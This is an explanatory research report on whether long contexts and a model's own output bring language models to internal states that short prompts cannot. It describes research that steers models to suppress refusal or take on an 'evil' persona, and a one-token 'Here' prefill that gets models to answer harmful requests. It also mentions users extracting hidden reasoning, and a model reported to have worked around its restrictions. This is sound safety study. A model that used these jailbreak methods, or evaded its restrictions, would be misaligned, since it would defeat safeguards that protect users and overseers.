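# How long contexts and a model's own output change the internal states a language model reaches

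## What does it mean for an input to reach an internal state?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. From all the text in front of it, the model computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, which determine what it writes next. In a long conversation or an automated task, that text can be as long as several novels, and the model may have written much of it. Safety researchers want to know whether such contexts produce internal states that a short question cannot, and whether the model's behaviour changes when they do. The answer depends heavily on what counts as the same state.

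### From text to activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The word "red" can be a different token when it has a space in front of it. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2 had about 50,000, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026).

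The context is everything the model can read when it computes the next token. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the developer's standing instructions, every message, documents, images, tool results, and the model's own output, including its written reasoning. Most current Claude models accept a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, and can write up to 128,000 tokens per request.

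Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe how a transformer processes its input in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first looks up a vector for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token position, so a 96-layer model that reads a thousand tokens computes about 96,000 activations.

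One token can affect another's activations only through attention. At position *i*, an attention head computes a weighted sum of the vectors at positions *j* ≤ *i*, weighting each vector by how well it matches the one at *i*. Because no position draws on later ones, appending 100,000 tokens to a prompt doesn't change any of the original prompt's activations. The added text can change only the activations that come after it, most importantly the one at the last position, which the model uses to predict the next token.

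*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream at the first layers as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, and appends it to the context. Then the computation runs again for the new position.

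This loop, in which each generated token becomes input to the next step, is autoregressive feedback. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, write it as a rule for a growing sequence **x**(*t*):

- **x**(*t*+1) = **x**(*t*) + *u*, if someone outside supplies the token *u*;
- **x**(*t*+1) = **x**(*t*) + *x′*, if nobody does, where the model draws *x′* from its own predictions given **x**(*t*).

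The plus sign means "append". Tokens of the form *x′* are self-generated, and once they are in the sequence, the network processes them as it would the same tokens from any other source. Developers use this when they write a prefill, which is text placed in the model's turn as if the model had written it. The loop also runs across the turns of a conversation, because each Claude response becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic notes that newer models also keep their earlier reasoning in the context by default, while many older ones dropped it.

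### Directions, projections and steering

A vector with thousands of coordinates is hard for people to interpret, so researchers look for directions in activation space along which an activation's position varies with some property, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations on texts that have the property and subtract the average on texts that lack it.

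In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a version of this to measure a model's character. Developers train chat models to present themselves as a helpful assistant, but the same models can play other characters. The researchers instructed three open-weight models to play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model's default character. The result is a direction they called the Assistant Axis. The position of a model's activations along it roughly measures how closely the model is keeping to its default character at a given moment.

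The projection of an activation is how far it lies along such a direction. Suppose that activations had only two coordinates and that the direction was *d* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation (4, 2) then has the projection

4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.

The activation (0, 5) has the projection 0 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8, which is also 4. The two activations differ only in a direction perpendicular to *d*, so they have the same value for the property that *d* tracks.

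In steering, an experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, leaving the text in the context unchanged. For example, subtracting 3*d* from (4, 2) gives (2.2, −0.4), whose projection is 1. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives a general definition in which the same vector is added at every token position, so later positions are also computed from the altered activations of earlier ones. When Lu and colleagues steered their models away from the Assistant end of the axis, the models identified more readily as other entities, and under stronger steering they often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Because the experimenters changed the projection themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation that the projection affects behaviour.

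A soft prompt falls between steering and ordinary text. It is a sequence of input vectors that an experimenter chooses freely, none of which has to correspond to a token.

Directions are an imperfect way to measure internal states. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they point different ways, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. A low projection on one refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing refusal at all.

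### Three senses of "reach"

An activation is an exactly reachable state if some text produces it in the unmodified model, with every value matching. A region of activation space, such as all activations with a projection onto *d* below 1.5, is reachable if some text produces an activation inside it. A text reaches a behaviour if the model produces a certain kind of output after reading it, such as instructions it would normally refuse to give.

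In the small example, steering produced the activation (2.2, −0.4). A text that produced (3, −1) would have a projection of 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so it would miss the steered state but land in the same region. Mishra and colleagues prove that text almost never reproduces a steered activation exactly, but text may still bring the model to a state that is equivalent for every practical purpose.

The exact sense is too easily met to be a useful test of what long contexts do. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens, and Gemma 3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵⁴. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but each is a valid input, and so is every longer text. Two different texts almost surely give different activations, a result that Mishra and colleagues take from Nikolaou and colleagues. A misspelt greeting or a stray comma at the end of a novel therefore puts the model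 in a state it has never been in before, so we cannot use the exact sense to identify the contexts that deserve worry.

The exact sense is too strict for anyone aiming at a particular target. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs a user can obtain from a model by prompting. Prompts are discrete, so the values they can produce form a countable set with gaps, and there may be no prompt that gives a formality score of exactly one-third. The paper therefore accepts any score within 0.05 of one-third. No tolerance is needed when the measured value is a category, such as toxic or non-toxic. The paper measures outputs, but the same tolerance suits activations if the measured value is a projection.

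One text is enough to prove a region reachable. Showing that short prompts cannot reach it is much harder, and the sampling bound in *GenCtrl* gives an idea of the cost. Divide the measured range into *N* bins, and suppose the aim is to see, with confidence 1 − δ, every bin that a random prompt hits with probability at least *p*. The number of prompts to sample is then at least

max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)).

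For ten bins, 95 percent confidence and *p* = 0.05, this comes to 104 prompts. For bins that only one prompt in a million hits, it is about 5.3 million. The guarantee also covers only the distribution the experimenter sampled from, so someone deliberately searching for odd prompts may find what random sampling missed.

Deliberate search can find very short prompts that control a model's next token. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and looked for prompts of at most ten tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. In tests on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, they succeeded at least 97 percent of the time for the token that actually came next, and at least 85 percent of the time for the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely. Adding four tokens or fewer was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the top prediction.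 Very short prompts can therefore reach many outputs in the behavioural sense, but a single next token is a small piece of behaviour. The result leaves open whether ten tokens could turn a refusal into a page of instructions, or keep a model out of character for twenty replies.

Regions also do not correspond one-to-one with behaviours. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) starts from the problem that two interventions can have the same effect on a model's behaviour without identifying a single internal representation. A new behaviour therefore does not prove that the model has reached a new region, and a projection may shift without changing the output. Showing that a region affects behaviour requires an intervention. Lu and colleagues clamped activations to keep their projection onto the Assistant Axis within its normal range, which made harmful or bizarre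 answers rarer while preserving the models' capabilities. This is good evidence that, at least for that axis, the region matters for behaviour.

### The question, stated precisely

Do long or self-written contexts bring a model into regions of its internal state space that matter for its behaviour and that prompts of a few dozen tokens cannot reach?

The words "otherwise closed" matter because a plain instruction to play a ghost can already move a model far from its default character. If a hundred turns of conversation end at the same projection, the conversation has opened no new region. The conversation may still be the more worrying case, since nobody asked for the change.

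Several kinds of context could affect which internal states a model reaches. A many-shot prompt puts dozens or hundreds of example exchanges before the real question. Long conversations can produce persona drift, a gradual movement away from the character that developers trained the model to present. A model that mostly reads its own output may end up in an attractor, a region or pattern that runs from different starting points settle into. Other examples are long stretches of reasoning and agent runs, in which a model works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Most of these contexts are both long and partly written by the model, so comparing them only with short prompts cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of self-written text.

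The question matters for safety because developers train and test models on a limited range of contexts. *Safactory* (2026) observes that static questions and single-round attacks still dominate testing. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade as a conversation grew. However, the company later reported more than 95 percent reliability in longer conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described pausing internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model had worked around its restrictions in ways that existing tests had not caught.

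## Does a longer prompt enlarge the set of reachable states in principle?

Each token added to a prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. Whether all these prompts lead a model to new states depends on what "reach" means and on how finely the model's arithmetic can distinguish states. Several groups have proved relevant theorems, but each theorem relies on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

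### Different prompts give different activations

In the result of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, "almost surely" means with probability 1, and the randomness lies in the model's weights, the numbers that developers draw at random before training and then adjust. The proof, as Mishra and colleagues restate it, keeps the two prompts fixed and lets the weights Θ vary. Let **r**(Θ) and **r′**(Θ) be the activations that the two prompts produce, and define

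h(Θ) = ‖**r**(Θ) − **r′**(Θ)‖².

The two activations coincide exactly when h(Θ) = 0. If the model's feedforward networks use a smooth function such as tanh or GELU, then h is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Random starting weights therefore fall outside that set with probability 1. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that this remains true after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure.

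One consequence is that the prompt can be recovered from its activations. An algorithm called SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one gives a matching activation, then keeps that token and moves to the second position. Mishra and colleagues recovered their test prompts this way in all three small models they used.

In the exact sense, then, longer prompts always add reachable states, but the proof assumes exact real numbers, and computers round. If an activation has 1,000 coordinates stored in 16 bits each, it can take at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁶, values. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more possible 931-token prompts than that, so some of them must produce the same activation at the last position of a given layer. Those prompts can still lead to different later tokens, because the model also uses the activations at earlier positions when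 it computes those tokens.

### No prompt exactly reproduces a steered state

The possible prompts, however long, form a countable set, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Activation space is continuous, and a countable set of points takes up none of its volume. Mishra and colleagues use this contrast to explain why steering takes a model to states that no prompt reproduces, which they prove for three kinds of steering vector.

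Their Theorem 4.2 covers steering vectors drawn at random. The proof treats the distance between a steered activation and an ordinary one as a function of both the weights and the steering vector. This function is also real-analytic, and it isn't zero everywhere because it equals h when the steering vector is zero. The probability that the two activations match exactly is therefore zero.

In practice, researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors depend on the weights. Theorem 4.4 covers the usual steering vector, the difference between two average activations, provided that each average comes from at least two prompts. Theorem 4.5 covers an adversary who chooses the vector to force a match. The adversary can always do this at a single position by using the difference between the two activations as the steering vector, but the activations at the next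 position almost surely won't match.

Mishra and colleagues note that the results hold for prompts of any length, so adding tokens cannot close the gap exactly, though it might make the gap very small. Prompts produce only countably many states, but these could in principle lie densely in the part of activation space that a model uses. The rational numbers are also countable and take up no length on the number line, yet every interval contains one. A model with a limited context has only finitely many prompts, so gaps of some size must exist, but the theorems do not give their size. Mishra and colleagues call the unreached parts of activation space "holes", although their theorems establish only that particular points are missing. They leave closeness within a tolerance to future work. The theorems also do not cover quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers with very few bits,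 but the researchers saw the same pattern in an experiment with a 4-bit model.

The researchers steered three models of roughly half a billion to one billion parameters with two vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that adds an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. SipIt found no match for the steered activations, even at the first token. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it in its normal way.

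The search did not cover longer prompts with different wording, so the researchers also tried other methods, including up to 64 example exchanges, trained prefixes and direct instructions to copy the steered answer. None reproduced the steered activations, which is reasonable evidence that steered states are hard to approach with text. But the experiments measured distance across all coordinates at once, so a prompt could still match a steered state's projection onto the refusal direction, and that projection may be what matters for predicting refusals.

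### A longer prompt can have more influence

Bhargava and colleagues studied how far someone who controls only part of the context can shift a model's computation. Their self-attention control theorem concerns a single attention layer. Part of the input is fixed, and a controller may add any *k* vectors up to a maximum size. The goal is to make the layer produce a particular output at the fixed positions.

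The theorem follows from the fact that attention computes a weighted average. At a given position, let *A* be the total weight on the fixed tokens and *B* the total weight on the controller's vectors, before the layer divides by *A* + *B*. Suppose that the fixed tokens alone would give an output with a component of size *p* perpendicular to the target. In the combined average, they still contribute *pA*/(*A* + *B*) of this unwanted component. The controller's vectors can cancel at most *sB*/(*A* + *B*), where *s* is the largest contribution a vector can make per unit of weight. Cancelling the error therefore requires *pA* ≤ *sB*. If each of the *k* vectors can have a weight of at most *w*, then *B* is at most *kw*, and the target is unreachable whenever

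*p* > *k* × (*sw*/*A*).

For example, if *p* is 5 and *sw*/*A* is 0.5, the theorem rules out the target for every control prompt of fewer than ten tokens. For prompts of ten or more tokens, the theorem no longer rules out the target, but it doesn't prove that any prompt reaches it.

The right-hand side grows in proportion to *k*, so longer control prompts leave fewer outputs provably out of reach. But *A* is a sum over the fixed tokens, so it grows as they are added. If the fixed text doubles in length, with similar weights on the new tokens and the same error *p*, the controller needs about twice as many tokens to have the same chance. The controller's share of the context therefore matters more than the length of the control prompt.

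Bhargava and colleagues list as an open problem extending the theorem to complete transformer blocks, which include feedforward networks and a residual stream. The theorem is therefore best read as an explanation of why length helps, and it gives no estimate of how many tokens a real model would need.

### How many outputs can a prompt select?

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, put a limit on complete models by counting. They consider soft prompts of *m* vectors, each with *d* coordinates, and every limit on soft prompts also applies to ordinary text. They assume that all the vectors lie within a distance *r* of zero, and that the model cannot distinguish two inputs that fall into the same small cube with sides of length *ε*. The number of prompts that the model can tell apart is then at most

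(1 + 2*r*/*ε*)^(*dm*).

Under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its highest-scoring token, each of these prompts leads to one output. The same number therefore limits how many different outputs the prompts can produce. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ⁿ sequences of *n* tokens, so some sequences must be out of reach when

*n* > *m* × *d* × ln(1 + 2*r*/*ε*) / ln *V*.

If *d* = 1,000, 2*r*/*ε* = 1,000 and *V* = 150,000, the right-hand side is *m* × 1,000 × 6.909 / 11.918, or about 580*m*. One vector could select freely among sequences of at most about 580 tokens, and five vectors among sequences of at most about 2,900. Beyond that limit, the largest possible share of sequences that are reachable falls by a factor of 150,000 with each additional token, so it is practically zero after a few more.

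For ordinary text, the limit is much lower. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows only *V*ᵐ prompts of *m* tokens, so under greedy decoding these prompts can produce at most *V*ᵐ different outputs, or about one freely chosen output token per prompt token. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument to show that some long answers cannot be produced by any much shorter prompt.

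Random sampling loosens these limits slightly, because the model can produce an inaccessible sequence by chance. But Meyer and colleagues point out that no prompt can make such a sequence more than 50 percent likely. If a sequence were more likely than that, each of its tokens would be the most likely one at its position, and greedy decoding would produce it.

To test the predictions, Meyer and colleagues used Kuratov and colleagues' "cramming" procedure. They froze a model's weights, chose a target text, and tried to adjust one to five soft-prompt vectors so that the model reproduced the target exactly. The targets were passages from books and strings of random tokens, with 20 targets for each combination of length and number of vectors. The models came from the Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had up to about three billion parameters.

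In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, nearly all attempts succeeded up to a certain length, then the success rate dropped sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Attempts succeeded at greater lengths for passages from books than for random strings, probably because a model can predict much of a natural text without help. The experiments support the claim of linear growth, although a failed search may only mean that the optimisation missed a suitable prompt.

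The measured growth was well below the theoretical limit, by a factor of less than 10 according to the paper's abstract. In the detailed results for seven models, however, the basic limit was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured value. This limit assumes that activations fill a whole ball and that every token occupies an equal part of it. With more realistic shapes and sizes, the factor fell to between 4.6 and 10.8.

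A longer prompt can therefore select among more outputs, and the length of the output it can select grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. This is less alarming for safety than it may sound, because nearly all the additional sequences are meaningless. Researchers worry about kinds of behaviour, and each kind includes an enormous number of sequences. For example, a request of a few tokens for a sonnet about rain can produce more than a hundred tokens of verse, though it cannot determine which sonnet the model writes. Some behaviours might require a long prompt because no short description brings them about, but counting sequences cannot establish whether such behaviours exist.

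### Does the growth ever stop?

Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit that holds for prompts of any length. Attention depends on the proportions of the different vectors in its input, so without information about position, a prompt in which every token appears twice gives the same result as the original. One can therefore describe a prompt by the percentage of each vector it contains, and the paper extends this description to include the order of the tokens. Meyer and colleagues then assume that the model cannot distinguish two prompts whose percentages are close enough, however long the prompts are. Under this assumption, there are only finitely many distinguishable prompts, and beyond some length additional tokens produce no new outputs.

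This limit does not affect real systems. With the values from the example above, it begins to exclude output sequences at a length of about 10³³⁰¹ tokens, while current models accept contexts of about 10⁶ tokens.

The authors also acknowledge that the assumption is much stronger than ordinary rounding. They offer a weaker one, that deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of the tokens makes no difference to the model, and consider it trivially true for a fraction of 0.001 percent. But in a context of a million tokens, that is ten tokens, enough for a password. A model that can repeat the password when asked has distinguished the prompt that contains it from the one that doesn't.

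Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent on short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed between models. They interpret this as a sign that the set of accessible outputs eventually stops growing. A likelier explanation is that the models were trained only on short strings, since the threshold predicted by their theory is far beyond the lengths tested.

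In special cases, rounding can make long inputs indistinguishable much sooner. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over *n* tokens, changing one of them shifts the average by about 1/*n*. In the common 16-bit format fp16, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so with several thousand tokens the shift can disappear in rounding. Barbero and colleagues (2024) found that transformers struggle to copy long sequences reliably in artificial tests, such as those using sequences that differ by only a few tokens. A head that concentrates its weight on a few relevant tokens largely avoids the problem.

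### When the prompt drowns out the question

Long prompts may reduce a user's influence well before they exhaust the model's precision. Yu and colleagues compare two questions that have the same length and end in the same token, with the same long prefix in front of each. They prove that the scores the model gives to possible next tokens differ by at most

*C* × (length of the question) / (length of the prefix),

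where *C* is a constant that depends only on the model. If the prefix is long enough, the model therefore gives nearly the same answer to both questions. The authors call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". It limits the states that the question can select, but whoever writes the prefix can still choose among many.

The cause is again that attention averages over tokens. Activations in a given model are bounded, so the ratio between any two tokens' attention weights is also bounded. As the prefix grows, the share of attention on a fixed number of question tokens therefore shrinks toward zero. The last token needs separate treatment because its vector goes directly into the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction.

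How soon this happens depends on *C*, which could be enormous because attention weights grow exponentially with the match score between two tokens. If match scores range from −10 to 10, one question token can have e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the weight of a prefix token. Twenty question tokens could then receive nearly all the attention even after a million-token prefix. The theorem describes what must happen as a prefix grows forever, so it doesn't imply that today's contexts are long enough for the effect.

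The same dilution weakens a short prompt when the answer is long, because the answer fills most of the context. Yu and colleagues measure this with the average loss per token, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the required answer. They prove that adding the prompt hardly changes this average if the answer is long enough and the prompt's length grows no faster than the answer's length raised to some power below 1, such as its square root.

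However, the proof compares the model's predictions for the same answer with and without the prompt. In use, a prompt changes the first words of the answer, and those words influence the rest. For instance, if the prompt is an instruction to reply in French, the French text the model has already written would help keep the rest in French, even if the instruction itself received almost no attention. Short prompts can therefore have lasting effects that the theorem doesn't measure.

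Yu and colleagues combine the two kinds of dilution to show that prompts cannot make a fixed model give every possible set of answers. Suppose two questions of equal length should receive the same very long answer, except for the last token. Only a long prompt can single out such a specific answer. But after a long prompt and a long answer, the difference between the two questions barely affects the model's prediction of the last token, so the model cannot give a high probability to the correct last token in both cases.

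In a small experiment from the same paper, Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-120B attempted 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the first attempt, Qwen-7B solved 12 and GPT-OSS-120B solved 59, with or without a one-sentence request for a step-by-step proof. When the models were given hints condensed from each problem's solution, about a tenth as long as the answer, the scores rose to 42 and 84. With the hints for all 90 problems in one prompt, the scores were 30 and 77. In some of the failures, the models applied a method from another problem's hint.

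The results suggest that irrelevant material makes the useful part of a prompt harder to use. The effect is far too weak to count as domination, because a model whose answers barely depended on the question could not have solved 77 different problems. The comparison between short and medium prompts is weak evidence about the effect of length, because the medium prompts contained the main ideas of the solutions.

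### Proofs that prompts can do anything

Theorems showing that prompting is universal do not contradict these limits because they concern different situations, as Yu and colleagues explain. Hu and colleagues (2025) and Wang and Lin (2025) proved that prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite set of questions and answers, but they used soft prompts. Qiu and colleagues (2025) proved that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that a single transformer can carry out any computation a computer can if it is given the right prompt, but they constructed that transformer's weights for the purpose. Nakada and colleagues (2025) likewise designed a transformer whose prompts can approximate a broad class of smooth functions.

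Yu and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions and any maximum answer length, there is a transformer that can produce any chosen set of answers within that length, given the right prompt. No question on the list can be the beginning of another, and the transformer's designer must know the questions in advance.

These results show what the transformer architecture allows if someone can choose the weights or the input vectors. They give little information about a model whose weights come from training on text and whose users can supply only tokens, and they don't imply that a long enough prompt can put such a model into any desired state.

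### What very short prompts can already do

If short prompts already reach most of the behaviours that matter, longer prompts can add little. The next-token experiments of Bhargava and colleagues suggest that this is the case. With prompts of ten tokens or fewer, the model predicted the token that actually came next in at least 97 percent of 5,000 passages, each 8 to 32 tokens long.

Arbitrary targets were harder to reach. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of possible next tokens, they reached only 46 percent of them on Falcon-7b. Among the tokens they reached, those the model had ranked near the bottom did not need longer prompts than those it had ranked near the top. Some of the failures may be due to the search method, so the true share of reachable tokens could be higher.

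Controlling one next token is a weak test of controlling sustained behaviour. The target only has to be the most likely token, so if the probabilities are spread thinly, a model that samples its output may still rarely choose it. The search also fits each prompt to one passage and one target. To control a hundred-token answer this way, a prompt would have to succeed at every token. If each step succeeded independently 97 percent of the time, the whole sequence would succeed about 5 percent of the time, although real steps aren't independent and a good start can make the rest of an answer much more likely. A lasting change of character would also have to persist through later user messages, which the prompt's writer can't know in advance. Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of more than one token to future work.

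Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their replies to 572 harmful requests with the single token "Here". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 4 percent to 93 percent, compared with 99 percent for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 40 percent to 98 percent. The researchers scored replies by searching for certain strings, which can count an evasive or harmless reply as a success, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a single token at the start of a reply can affect much more than the next token, without reproducing the state that steering creates.

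The attack failed completely on a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, although steering still succeeded on 91 percent of the requests. The model was therefore capable of behaviour that a very short text did not produce, but a longer text might have produced it.

Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a prompt of limited length can make a given transformer produce a required answer with a given loss, even for a single question. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. The proof relies on specially constructed transformers, and searches on real models often succeed, as the next-token experiments show. However, a failed search for a short prompt is only weak evidence that the behaviour requires a long one.

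## Does text the model writes itself take it anywhere that pasted text would not?

In a long conversation or an agent run, the model writes much of its own context. In an ordinary transformer, an outsider who can supply the same tokens in the same positions can produce any internal state that the model's own text leads to. However, there are important exceptions, and the work the model does to find the text also matters.

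### The same tokens give the same state

Each activation depends only on the model's weights, the token at its position and the tokens before it, and the software appends a token the model wrote in the same way as one a user supplied. Someone who pasted in a model's 5,000-token answer, token for token after the same prompt, would therefore recreate every state the model reached while writing it. The definition Bhargava and colleagues use even lets a person outside the model override the model's choice of token at any step.

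Pasted text can have the same words as text the model wrote but different tokens. When a user quotes a model's answer in a message, the markers around it differ from those around the model's own turn. The software may also split the pasted text differently. For example, a model can write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", where the software would turn the pasted word into one.

### How many paths a short prompt opens

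Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the output, so *m* freely chosen tokens from a vocabulary of *V* can lead to at most *V*ᵐ trajectories, however long the model continues. A run of *n* tokens passes through *n* new contexts, so all the prompts together lead to at most *n* × *V*ᵐ new contexts. Extending the runs from 100 tokens to 100,000 multiplies this limit by 1,000, whereas each added token multiplies the number of possible texts by *V*. Greedy generation can therefore take a short prompt into very long contexts, but only into a tiny fraction of those that exist.

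Random sampling removes the limit, because the function that converts scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Every continuation is therefore possible, even from an empty prompt. Some services exclude the least likely tokens, which makes some continuations impossible again. Without such a cutoff, the useful question is how likely the model is to reach a state, rather than whether it can.

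Any particular long text is very unlikely. If each of 1,000 tokens had a probability of one-half, the whole text would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. But an enormous number of texts can lead to the same region or behaviour, and their probabilities add up. If one conversation in a million led to a certain behaviour, it would occur about 100 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations, without anyone trying to cause it.

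### Text that users may not write

Most people use a model through an interface that may not let them write everything the model can. An older Anthropic page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, invited developers to write the opening of Claude's reply, called a prefill, for instance to skip a preamble or keep a role-play character consistent. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support prefills, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software company Agno. A request with a prefill now returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

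Hidden reasoning is even harder for users to write. Anthropic's service returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects the request if anyone has changed the conversation before such a block, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed instead. Anthropic added the check because users could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning, and could then train other models on it. OpenAI also withholds the text of its models' reasoning, although the reasoning takes up space in the context. From GPT-5.6 on, its models also read their reasoning from earlier turns by default.

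Users of these services therefore cannot recreate every state that the model reaches by itself. The hidden reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, so the obstacle is the interface. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains this in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), using OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS as an example. The model has learned to write its reasoning between special markers, and a program sends the text between them to a separate stream.

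The company that runs a model can put any text in the model's turn, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. Some hosting services allow this to a limited extent. Huawei Cloud, for example, shows a developer starting DeepSeek-V3.2's turn with the first characters of a Python function. Anthropic says that even with Claude, a developer can add a whole turn by another provider's model to the end of a conversation, but only the turn's text and tool calls. But an outside researcher cannot write the start of Claude's hidden reasoning and see how it continues.

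### Rounding differences

A model normally processes all the positions of a pasted text together. When it writes, it processes one new position at a time and reuses earlier results stored in the key-value cache, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes. The two procedures agree in exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. In fp16, for example, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048 again, as does adding a second 1, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 2,048 gives 2,050.

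*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared fp16 runs that used the cache with runs that did not. The outputs consistently differed, and a control experiment in 32-bit arithmetic showed that the order of addition was the cause. Strictly speaking, text the model writes and the same text pasted in do not always lead to exactly the same state.

Such a rounding difference affects the output mainly when two tokens have almost the same score, so a tiny change can decide between them. The two texts then diverge, but someone could have pasted either one. Rounding is therefore unlikely to take the model to a region that pasted text cannot reach. Its effects are also not specific to self-written text, since greedy output can change when a service switches between 16-bit number formats.

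### Models that feed back vectors instead of tokens

The equivalence fails for latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps without writing them as tokens. The best-known design is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that Coconut takes the activation at one reasoning position and uses it directly as the input vector for the next, as if it were the vector of a real word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

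*h*ₜ = *F*(*E*(*x*), *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ) and *e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ).

*E*(*x*) is the vectors of the prompt's tokens, and *F* is the transformer, read at its last position. The function *g* either leaves the activation *h*ₜ unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to writing tokens.

*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) points out that in ordinary decoding every input must be one of the vectors in the vocabulary, while latent tokens come from a continuous space. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, but a vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers could carry up to 16,000. According to *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), a latent token can in principle represent several possible reasoning paths at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

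In effect, a model like Coconut generates its own soft prompt. The vectors it feeds back will almost never coincide with the vectors of real tokens, so the set of possible inputs grows, and text is unlikely to reproduce the resulting activations exactly. However, Coconut computes these vectors from the prompt without random sampling, so *m* prompt tokens still lead to at most *V*ᵐ latent trajectories.

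It is less clear whether the additional states affect behaviour. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) lists many variants tried since Coconut, including some that refine a fixed block of vectors in parallel and others that start from noise and gradually remove it. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* mixes the fed-back activation with the model's predictions over the vocabulary to keep the process stable, which suggests that raw activations do not work well as inputs on their own. For chess, *The Weight of Silence* argues that the trained weights contribute more than the latent "scratchpad". If that is true more generally, the additional states may matter less than their novelty suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, both count their current models' reasoning in tokens, so text those models write appears to lead to the same states as identical pasted text.

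### Do models treat their own words differently?

The text that people paste into a model's turn is seldom the text the model would have written. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how models respond to the difference. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions,

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0, and if two tokens are equally likely, it is about 0.69.

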